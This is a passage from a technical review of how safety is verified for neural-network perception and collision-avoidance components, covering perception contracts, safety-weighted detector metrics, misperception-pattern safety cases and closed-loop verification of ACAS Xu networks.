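*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from staying inside a region to returning to one. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The contract permits only errors under which this quantity still falls. For the landing aircraft, the target is to be within 3.6 m of the planned path. The algorithm found such contracts, along with the lighting or weather in which they hold, for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with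 varying light and snow.

The proof guarantees that the aircraft eventually reaches the target, but a landing from 2.3 km at 10 m/s lasts less than four minutes. The proof requires the Lyapunov function to fall by only 0.001 per second. At that rate, an aircraft 5 m off the path would need about 100 minutes to get within 3.6 m. The simulated aircraft presumably converges much faster, but a proof about landing would have to include the time limit.

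### Deriving the condition without the network

All of these contracts use samples of a particular network's errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, uses only models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, with no network or images. It starts by allowing perception to give any estimate at any time. An algorithm then finds and removes every sequence of estimates that would lead to a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's sequence of outputs that still guarantees the system's safety. Any network that doesn't satisfy this condition could cause a failure.

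They applied this to the taxiing aircraft, with three position bands (left, centre and right) and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. From the weakest assumption, a second algorithm extracts a separate rule for individual states. For example, when the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, three estimates are safe:

- right of the line, heading right
- right of the line, heading straight
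- in the centre, heading right

All three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of them as errors. When the aircraft is right of the line but heading straight, it has more room, and six of the nine estimates are safe.

These rules are stricter than the weakest assumption, but testers can apply them to single labelled images rather than sequences. The calculation also scales to finer divisions, taking about 80 seconds with 101 position bands (303 possible estimates).

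Mitra and colleagues describe another tool, Pacti, which derives such requirements by taking a quotient of contracts. Dividing the system's contract by the controller's gives what the perception component must guarantee for the two together to satisfy the system's contract. In the one-dimensional example, the system must stay between −1 and 1, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, and the quotient is the range of errors from *x* − 2 to *x* + 2. Pacti can also start from a minimum probability that the system meets its requirement and derive a condition on the network's confusion matrix. Testers can then check the measured matrix against that condition.

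### Conformance rests on samples

However carefully engineers derive a contract, the safety proof holds only if the network conforms to it, and the evidence for that is a finite set of images. For *n* independent samples, Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a standard bound: with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

For the 40,000 landing samples and 99.9% confidence, the last term is 0.9 percentage points, so true conformance would be at least 91.5%. However, the bound applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and the algorithm fitted this one to the same samples. Fresh samples would avoid the problem, though the difference is probably small with so many samples and a contract with a simple shape.

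The larger problem is that the proof requires every estimate to be within the contract. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates were within it and about 410 were not, an average of 14 per landing. The theorem therefore did not cover at least some of these landings, even though all were safe. Thirty successes in 30 landings show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in ten, and certifying a landing system requires a far lower rate.

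The conformance percentage is also not a probability of safety. Li and colleagues studied a racing drone whose perception was so erratic that they set the conformance target at 70%. It measured 72.4%, yet all 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions were safe. An estimate outside the contract may do no harm, because the contract is a cautious approximation and the next estimate can correct the course. High conformance, in turn, doesn't guarantee safety. At 99.9%, a landing with 1,000 estimates would still have one violation on average, and near the edge of the permitted region one could be enough to make the landing unsafe.

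Hsieh and colleagues warn against this reading for another reason. They sampled positions and lighting conditions evenly, but some occur more often than others in real driving. Li and colleagues likewise note that their results hold only while the conditions of use resemble those they sampled.

Still, testing against a contract has advantages over testing for accuracy. It ignores errors that the rest of the system can tolerate, and it reduces the work after retraining. The proof of correctness doesn't depend on the particular network, so it remains valid and developers only have to repeat the conformance test. If the new network makes different errors, however, they may need a new contract.

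Proofs of correctness are also getting easier to produce, because AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs about conventional software. Such proofs could cover the conventional code in a vehicle, such as the controller code that Hsieh and colleagues checked with an existing program checker after replacing the network with the contract.

This would help with conformance only if someone could first state mathematically which images the camera can deliver in each position. The lack of such a statement now prevents a proof. Some researchers supply one by modelling the camera and the scene geometrically. According to Hsieh and colleagues, one such study of aircraft landing used black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Mitra and colleagues describe another in which a road scene made of triangles with up to 800 edges took about an hour to analyse. AI might make these proofs faster or extend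 them to larger scenes, but they would still apply only to the modelled world. Finding out how that world differs from real rain on a real lens would still require empirical testing.

### Acting without ground truth

A contract compares the network's estimate with the true state. The true state isn't available to a car on the road, so the car can't check its own estimates against the contract.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. It is small enough to run as a monitor on the aircraft, with 7 states compared with 99 in the model of the controller and the aircraft. If the network produces a sequence of estimates that the assumption forbids, the system aborts. They calculated the probability of an abort from the error probabilities measured for TaxiNet. It approached 1 as runs got longer, but more slowly for a more accurate network.

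This monitor relies heavily on the motion model. The modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and responds deterministically to commands, so the sequence of estimates determines the commands and therefore the aircraft's position. A network that always output "centre, heading straight" would pass, because the modelled aircraft would roll straight down the line. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind could push the aircraft off course while the monitor kept accepting the same estimate.

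*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method, already in circulation by 2024, that uses the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. It picks the riskiest of these, and the controller acts as though that state were the true one. For example, if the network estimates that the car in front is 20 m away and the network can be wrong by up to 5 m, the controller brakes as it would for a car 15 m away.

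They tested this on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With ground truth in place of the networks, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and left its lane or hit the other car in the remaining 45. The correction kept it safe in 33 of those 45 (73%) and in all nine clear-weather scenarios. In those 33, the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with ground truth.

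The correction depends on conformance too. Miao and colleagues trained another neural network to produce the set of possible true states, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, instead of deriving the set from a proven contract. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The logs of the 12 failures included some cases in which the true state was outside the set.

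The published results also show a pattern that the paper does not discuss:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three methods ran with the same perception networks, weather and speed control, so the difference must come from the steering, either directly or because a different path produces different images.

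The definition of "riskiest" may be part of the explanation. The safety proof assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The assumption holds for braking, since braking hard enough for a gap of 15 m is also hard enough for 25 m, but it does not generally hold for steering. Suppose the vehicle in the one-dimensional example has an estimated offset of 0 and an error of up to 1 either way, so it could be at either edge of its lane. Both edges are equally risky, but they need opposite corrections. If the method picks the right edge, the controller moves the vehicle 0.5 to the left, and a vehicle that was actually at the left edge ends up at −1.5, outside its lane. With the uncorrected estimate of 0, the controller would not have moved it.

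## Object detectors in cars: weighting errors by their consequences

The contracts for lane keeping and landing limit how far an estimated position can be from the true one. An object detector can also miss an object or give it the wrong label. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing and must stop if someone is waiting there. Its developers will usually have three scores for the detector: recall (the share of real pedestrians it reports), precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real) and box overlap.

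Box overlap, or intersection over union, measures how well a detector's box fits an object. It is the area that the detector's box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 4 m long and the detector places an identical box 1 m too far away, the two share 3 m of the 5 m they cover, so the overlap is 0.6. The overlap is also 0.6 if the box is 1 m too close, but only the box too far away would make the car brake late.

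None of these scores depends on the object's distance from the car, so missing a pedestrian at 10 m lowers recall by the same amount as missing one at 80 m. At 15 m/s, the car in the earlier braking example needs 16 m to stop, so after a miss at 80 m it still has 64 m to detect the pedestrian. At 10 m it should already be braking, and a run of misses could make it release the brakes.

Safety standards have left the choice of score largely to manufacturers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined a draft of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. The draft called for at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects, and allowed "other relevant metrics".

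### Confusion matrices in the planner's terms

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray introduced a method that links the detector's errors to the requirement to stop. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* extends it. Their simulated car moves along a row of cells towards a crossing. The car must stop in the last cell before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, but not if the crossing is empty or contains some other object. It must never stop in an earlier cell. At each step the car acts on the detector's current output. As in the TaxiNet study, a Markov chain built from the confusion matrix gives the probability that the car meets these requirements.

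The detector with the highest recall is not always the best, because the requirement also forbids needless stops. In the chapter's model, a detector with 99% recall and 60% precision would report a pedestrian at an empty crossing in 33% of frames.

The team then used real errors from PointPillars, a detector that works on laser scans, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted the errors in several ways:

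- **By object.** Each pedestrian counts separately, either in one matrix for all distances or in one matrix for every 10 m.
- **By proposition.** The planner has to know whether there is a pedestrian ahead, but not how many. The matrix therefore records whether the detector was right about statements such as "there is a pedestrian", for everything within a band of distance.
- **By proposition and location.** The same statements apply to patches about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car.

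The published counts give these rates of correct answers for pedestrians. The last two columns cover bands and patches that contained pedestrians and no other objects:

| Distance | Each pedestrian | Whole distance band | Car-width patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 63.6% | 71.7% | 64.6% |
| 11–20 m | 66.2% | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 m | 62.3% | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| 31–40 m | 60.2% | 60.1% | 59.2% |

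The rates for whole bands are higher at close range because detecting one pedestrian in a group is enough. But the laser scans in all directions, so a band is a ring around the car. If one pedestrian is at the crossing and another is behind the car, detecting only the one behind the car still counts as a success.

The chapter shows the resulting probabilities of stopping correctly as curves, without exact figures. The probability is lowest when counting by object, higher by patch, and highest by proposition over whole bands. The differences in the table are small, but they compound over an approach. If the car needed three correct answers in a row within 10 m, and errors were independent, it would get them 26% of the time at the per-pedestrian rate, 27% at the patch rate and 37% at the whole-band rate. The highest figure is the least trustworthy because it includes credit for irrelevant detections.

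This detector misses over a third of pedestrians at every distance, so splitting the data by distance matters less than one might expect. The computed probabilities are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ or better that, according to the chapter, such applications often need. The chapter attributes the low probabilities partly to using a single sensor and partly to the lack of tracking. In a separate calculation, the probability of stopping correctly came close to 1 once the detection rate exceeded 99%.

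The quotient of contracts described earlier reverses the calculation, giving the detection rate needed to meet a system requirement. In one example, the required probability of stopping correctly is 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. With the given controller, the detector must recognise pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never below 60%. That is about 96% at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. If a unit is a metre, PointPillars, at 63.6%, would fall short at distances under about 6 m. The system requirement is very weak, since at a distance of 5 the car has to stop correctly only about half the time.

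### Replacing the detector with sampled errors

A perception error model can include how long an error lasts and how far off a detected object's position is, which a confusion matrix does not record. The simulator gives the planner the true scene altered by a sampled error, such as a missed object, random noise or a constant bias, as in the experiments with Apollo by Piazzoni and colleagues.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* applies this to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind another. The car starts 10 m behind the leader at 1 m/s, the leader travels at 5 m/s, and the target gap is 5 m. The detector's misses begin and end at random and last 0.25 s on average. In the easier condition, an average of 2 s passes between the end of one miss and the start of the next, so the detector misses the leader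 11% of the time. In the harder condition, the average is a third of a second, and the detector misses the leader 43% of the time.

The study compared four controllers over 500 sampled runs. Three were common types (a standard car-following formula, a set of rules and a learned controller), and the fourth was a new design that accounts for the miss rate. With 11% misses and a lead car at constant speed, all four settled at the target gap. With 43% misses and a lead car that kept speeding up and slowing down, only the new controller did, and there were collisions among the other three after about 4 and 7 seconds.

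When the detector works, the new controller responds to errors in both the gap and the relative speed. During a miss, it responds only to relative speed. The controller must therefore know that the detector has missed the leader and still have a noisy estimate of the leader's speed. The paper justifies this by assuming that the leader's speed is constant, but the speed varied in the hardest test. A detector that reports an empty road would provide neither a speed estimate nor a sign that it had missed the leader.

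The paper also proves a condition under which the average squared error stays bounded despite the misses. The proof uses a separate Lyapunov function for each state of the detector and requires the expected value to fall even when the detector switches between states. This is weaker than proving that the car never hits anything. With a target gap of 5 m, an average squared error of 25 m² would be bounded, but typical errors would be as large as the gap. The proof assumes that the miss rates are known, although they change with weather and light.

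Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, add bias to the misses and noise. In 200 simulated trials of a similar task, the standard car-following formula led to potential collisions, and two new controllers avoided them. This test was probably easier than its miss rate suggests. The detector missed the leader 40% of the time, which sounds as severe as the harder test above, but the misses lasted only 0.03 s on average, less than one frame of a camera running at 10 frames a second, and long gaps do much more harm than short ones.

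Estimating a crash rate from such experiments also requires knowing how often dangerous situations arise. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) estimate this from recordings of human drivers, treating any deceleration of 2 m/s² or more as the sign of a hazard. In their model, the car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. On a fast road away from intersections, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 s on average before the car either detects it or crashes.

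### Scores and training weighted by danger

Simulating the whole car for every new detector takes time, so some researchers include the consequences of errors in the detector's score. *EPSM* reports an average safety score of about 0.7 for object detection, with individual results ranging from 0.02 to 1.00. In some cases, the detector had good precision and recall but missed a highly critical object.

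*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that requires the detector's box, seen from the car, to cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. The score does not penalize a box that is too large or too close. It covers only objects that the detector found, so the team averages it with the standard nuScenes score to account for missed and false detections. In the team's earlier closed-loop simulations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.806 for the standard score alone and 0.699 for mean average precision, a common summary of precision and recall.

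They also use a weighted form of box overlap in training. Each point of the true object has the weight (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α. For an object centred 10 m away and 4 m long, with α = 2, the near end has a weight of 1.56 and the far end 0.69. Covering the near end therefore counts more than twice as much as covering the far end, and about five times as much with α = 4.

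Liao and colleagues added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Training | Standard detection score | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 0.111% |
| Weighted, α = 2 | 51.68% | 0.086% |
| Weighted, α = 4 | 51.46% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30% while the standard score got slightly worse, so a developer who chose between these networks by that score would have picked the one with the most collisions.

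The collisions are rare, however. If the evaluation counted each of the 6,019 nuScenes validation frames once, the number of collisions fell from about seven to about five. The test also compares planned paths with recorded traffic, which does not react to the car, and such scores can differ from results in actual driving. The experiment is good evidence that the weighting changes the network's plans, but weaker evidence about how many crashes it would prevent.

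Another calculation in the paper shows how uncertain it can be to infer a crash rate from a score. It estimates that sharing data with roadside sensors would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The estimate multiplies the 7.5-point improvement in a safety-weighted score by a slope of about 0.37 collisions per point. The slope comes from an assumed correlation and assumed amounts of variation, not from measured collisions at the intersection. At the same slope, about 7 more points would eliminate collisions entirely, although the score would still be only about 76%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis "relies on strong assumptions".

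### When the planner or the brakes change

A score that reflects consequences depends on the rest of the car. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, propose a safety score for lane detection that requires the detector to see the lane for at least this distance:

1.1 × (*v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*)

A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. At 15 m/s with a delay of half a second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 24 m, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 36 m. A lane detector with a range of 30 m therefore passes in the first car and fails in the second. Confusion matrices labelled with propositions also depend on the rest of the system. If a new planner treats cyclists differently from other obstacles, "there is a cyclist" becomes a separate proposition, and someone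 has to count the errors again.

One reply is that the same detector can be safe in one car and unsafe in another, so a score that was the same for both would be wrong for at least one of them. Recounting the errors also takes little work if the developers have kept the detector's outputs. Retraining a network with a new weighting takes more work, and someone has to notice when an update to the planner makes the old score invalid.

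The alternative is a score that needs no information about the planner. The weighted overlap that Liao and colleagues use depends only on distance, so it can be applied to any car. But it gives a pedestrian stepping into the road the same weight as one walking away at the same distance. Liao and colleagues list time to collision, road layout and intent as possible additions. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which includes detection times in its score, warns that the score does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

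### Hazardous patterns of misperception

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), developed by Salay and colleagues, is a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It separates the parts of the argument that depend on the car from those that depend on the detector. The method starts from a dangerous situation and works out which sequences of detection errors would cause a crash. Each such sequence, together with its situation, is called a hazardous misperception pattern.

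Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, again with PointPillars as the detector:

1. Simulation and a physical model show that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 s causes a crash. At 10 frames a second, that is 5 frames.
2. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.
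3. In test frames with a vehicle ahead, the detector missed it 5.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.
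5. The team assumes one such approach every 500 m, which gives a probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ that any given frame ends in this type of crash.

The last figure applies to a tenth of a second, so at a steady 40 km/h it allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. Popov and colleagues put the rate needed to match an average German driver at below 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, almost 800 times lower. The crash bound is deliberately cautious because it assumes a stopped vehicle at every intersection and counts any 14 misses as a crash, even if they are scattered and the tracker would bridge them.

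When developers retrain the detector, they only need to measure the miss rates in step 3 again, but a new tracker or new brakes would change the pattern itself. Suppose the tracker dropped an object after 3 misses instead of 9, so that 8 misses could cause a crash. With the same detector, the bound for ordinary scenes would rise from 1 in 87,000 approaches to about 1 in 34. With ISCaP, the argument still depends on the rest of the car, but developers can see which numbers have to change.

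More data would help most in crowded scenes, which account for 89% of the bound. Their share is so large because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. The detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in the crowded frames. If that miss rate stayed the same in a much larger sample, the bound would fall by almost nine tenths without any change to the detector.

More data of this kind would not test the assumption that misses are independent. The car loses track of the vehicle only after 9 misses in a row. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.7%, this would happen in only about one approach in a billion. Salay and colleagues accept the assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the car would crash in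 at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the bound for all approaches.

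## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks that pass their own tests in a system that can still fail

A learned component can also make decisions instead of estimating the state of the world. One widely studied example recommends which way an aircraft should turn to avoid another.

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control. It is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), even small changes to these rules need extensive analysis because their effects are hard to predict. The intended successor, ACAS X, instead uses a policy that a computer derives by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of false alerts. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft,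 can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.

### Networks in place of a table

The computer's output is a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. An early ACAS Xu table for turns takes up more than 2 GB, even after its developers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. That is too much for current aircraft hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB.

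The system takes in seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the intruder's direction, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system uses a separate network for each combination of nine values of the vertical time and five previous advisories, so each network takes only the first five quantities as inputs. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right turns (1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3° per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

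### What Reluplex proved

Comparing the networks with the table at sample points cannot rule out a bad advisory between those points. Reluplex is a program that can prove that a property holds for every input in a range.

Each network has 300 units, and each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a linear formula, and easy to check, once we know which units output zero, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some units' values to be inconsistent with this rule. It then corrects those values, and splits the problem into two cases only when corrections to the same unit keep failing. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range, though there is a small risk that rounding errors in the program's arithmetic make this result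 wrong.

The team checked ten properties. In words, two of them are:

- **Property 3:** if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- **Property 5:** if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

Some properties apply to one network and others to many, which makes 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, including every check of properties 3 and 5. It found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. All but one of the violations were of property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table, and the team planned to correct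 it by retraining.

Such checks have become much faster. Some of the original ones took days, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a verification-tool contest that still uses the ten properties and limits each check to 116 seconds.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Sydney Katz contrasts two kinds of requirement in the slides for a thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023). The first, that the aircraft should always descend if the intruder is above it and both are in level flight, can be checked on a single output of the network. Meeting the second, that the aircraft should not collide, depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them.

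Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the second kind of requirement for the 45 networks. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft less than 500 ft (152 m) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Their model makes these assumptions:

- **Pilot:** the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and "clear of conflict" means that it flies straight.
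- **Timing:** the system issues a new advisory every second, and the model checks for collisions at the same interval.
- **Intruder:** it flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- **Sensors:** they make no errors.
- **Start:** the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range.

Most of these assumptions favour the system. TCAS, by comparison, allows the pilot five seconds to respond. A failure under these conditions is therefore strong evidence of a fault in the system itself, but a proof of safety would not cover delays or sensor errors.

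The search has four steps:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is exact, because the equations of motion for a fixed turn rate also work in reverse.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep only the ones in which they would issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
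4. Repeat from the situations that remain.

If none remain, no encounter can end in that set of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, it has found a path from a normal start to a near collision.

Step 3 would involve infinitely many situations, so Bak and Tran round the inputs to a grid and run the network once for each grid cell. When they find a path to a collision, they replay it with the original networks and use a finer grid if the collision disappears. The search found near collisions with the original networks, usually in less than a minute.

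### Four near collisions

Bak and Tran published four of these encounters in detail. A straight-line calculation from their starting positions shows how far apart the aircraft would have been without any advisories:

| Encounter | Own speed | Intruder's speed | Separation without turns | Separation with the advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder ahead on the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | about 490 ft | 309 ft |
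| 2. Intruder behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | about 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| 3. Different altitudes at first | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | about 56,000 ft | 499 ft |
| 4. Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | about 75 ft | under 500 ft |

For the third encounter, the figures are the horizontal distance when the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

The system caused the near collisions in encounters 2 and 3. Without its advisories in encounter 2, the intruder would have crossed behind the aircraft and overtaken it on the right, about 1.3 km away. The networks advised a right turn every second for 54 seconds, which took the aircraft into the intruder's path. Encounter 3 only just counts as a near collision, but without the advisories the two aircraft would have been about 17 km apart.

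In encounter 4, the aircraft were already on a collision course, and the system had about two minutes to prevent the collision. Less than 20 seconds before the end of the encounter, the intruder's direction changed from −180° to 180°. Both values mean directly behind, but the network receives two very different numbers, and the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision. Encounter 4 is also the most realistic of the four. Its aircraft fly at 111 and 390 ft/s (66 and 231 knots), which are ordinary speeds for a drone and a propeller aircraft, while the intruders in the other encounters fly faster than airliners normally cruise.

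Random simulation finds some failures of this kind but misses others. Out of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When altitude changed, the rate was about one in 20 million. In 150 million simulations with changing altitude, the aircraft never flew faster than 343 ft/s in an unsafe encounter, so none of the unsafe encounters resembled encounter 3.

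When Bak and Tran limited the search to aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, it found no path to a near collision. This proves that the system with rounded inputs is safe at those speeds, under the same assumptions. The proof took 32 minutes and covers encounters of any length. It does not cover the original networks. However, an aircraft's software could round its inputs in the same way, and Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification.

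An earlier study by Julian and Kochenderfer proved a simpler system safe at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. The proof took 227 processor-hours, but the method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

### Why the component proofs did not rule this out

None of the near collisions contradicts the Reluplex proofs. In the first three encounters, no situation along the path meets the conditions of any of the ten properties, so the networks could satisfy all ten and still fail in the same way.

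The proofs of properties 3 and 5 cover only situations in which the network's advice comes too late, which is narrower than the wording of the properties suggests. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s. At those speeds, the aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 ft in that time, so if they are at the same altitude, they pass within about 200 ft of each other whatever the network advises. Property 5 applies only at distances of 250 to 400 ft with no vertical separation, which Bak and Tran already count as a near collision.

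More properties of the same kind might not help, because the fault can lie in the series of advisories rather than in any single one. In encounter 1, turning right was correct at first. If the aircraft had stopped turning after 18 seconds, the intruder would have passed about 1,200 ft away. But the networks kept advising right turns for almost a minute, and the aircraft curved back towards the intruder's path. Judging any one of those advisories requires knowing what the system will advise next and how the aircraft will move.

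The Reluplex paper does not claim to prove that the system avoids collisions. It suggests combining its method with an analysis of safe regions to check whether following the networks' advice prevents them.

### From the prototype to aircraft in service

These results do not show that the collision-avoidance systems in service are unsafe. TCAS contains no neural networks. Bak and Tran analysed only the turn advisories of an early ACAS Xu prototype. The full system can also advise a climb or descent, which might have prevented some of the near collisions. ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty about the intruder's position. Christensen and colleagues note that the full systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as HCAS and VCAS, two open-source prototypes that researchers often use.

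Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table. Some of the near collisions might occur with the table too, so it is unclear how much of the fault comes from the networks.

Working with the open-source prototypes, Christensen and colleagues train a network to copy the table, run it on every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In the best designs, the network is right at least 97% of the time. The combined system then agrees with the table at every grid point and fits into the memory of current aircraft computers. But this guarantee covers only the component, so if the table contains a path to a collision, the combined system reproduces it.

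One can reasonably object to judging such a system by individual failures, because it could have a few failures like those in the table and still prevent far more collisions than it causes. Developers usually compare the number of near collisions in simulated traffic with and without the system. Katz, Moss and colleagues report an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it. However, an average of this kind can hide a fault that engineers could easily fix, such as the jump from −180° to 180°.

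### Newer closed-loop proofs

Most closed-loop verification methods work forwards, calculating everything the system could do from a given starting state. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes this to the particular difficulty of working backwards through a neural network. Bak and Tran avoid that difficulty by running the network on every rounded situation, which is practical only for networks with few inputs.

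*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) introduced algorithms that calculate earlier states without this kind of enumeration. They compute one set that is guaranteed to contain all the earlier states that lead to a given outcome, and another that contains only such states. Combined with forward analysis, the algorithms significantly outperformed previous methods on a set of benchmarks.

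The networks in these benchmarks are often small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies systems by repeatedly dividing a hard problem into easier ones. One of its examples is a cruise control that must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes abruptly. The cruise control's network has five layers of 20 units. It receives speeds and distances as numbers and uses no camera.

Forward methods also cover only a limited time, because their approximation errors add up from step to step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes VerSAILLE, a method that avoids this limit. VerSAILLE starts from a proof of which actions keep the system safe indefinitely, with no network involved. It then turns this into a property of the network's inputs and outputs that component-level tools can check. The safety guarantee holds for any network with that property, and VerSAILLE has been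 demonstrated on collision-avoidance benchmarks. As with the perception contracts for lane keeping, the component property implies the system property because it is derived from the system.

### The risk of each missed detection

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, but an aircraft may have to detect the intruder with a camera. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated aircraft that uses a neural network to detect intruders in camera images. When the network detects one, a controller loosely based on ACAS X can command the aircraft to climb or descend at 8 m/s. A near collision here means passing within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally.

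The method calculates how much each perception error adds to the risk in each state. It first replaces the camera and network with an error model, in this case the chance of missing an intruder at a given relative altitude and time before the aircraft pass. It then works backwards from the moment of passing to calculate a risk ρ(*s*, *ε*). This is the expected cost of making error *ε* in state *s*, if later errors follow the error model. The cost is higher the closer the aircraft are in altitude when they pass. The importance of accurate perception in a state is:

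*w*(*s*) = (highest ρ(*s*, *ε*) over all errors) − ρ(*s*, no error)

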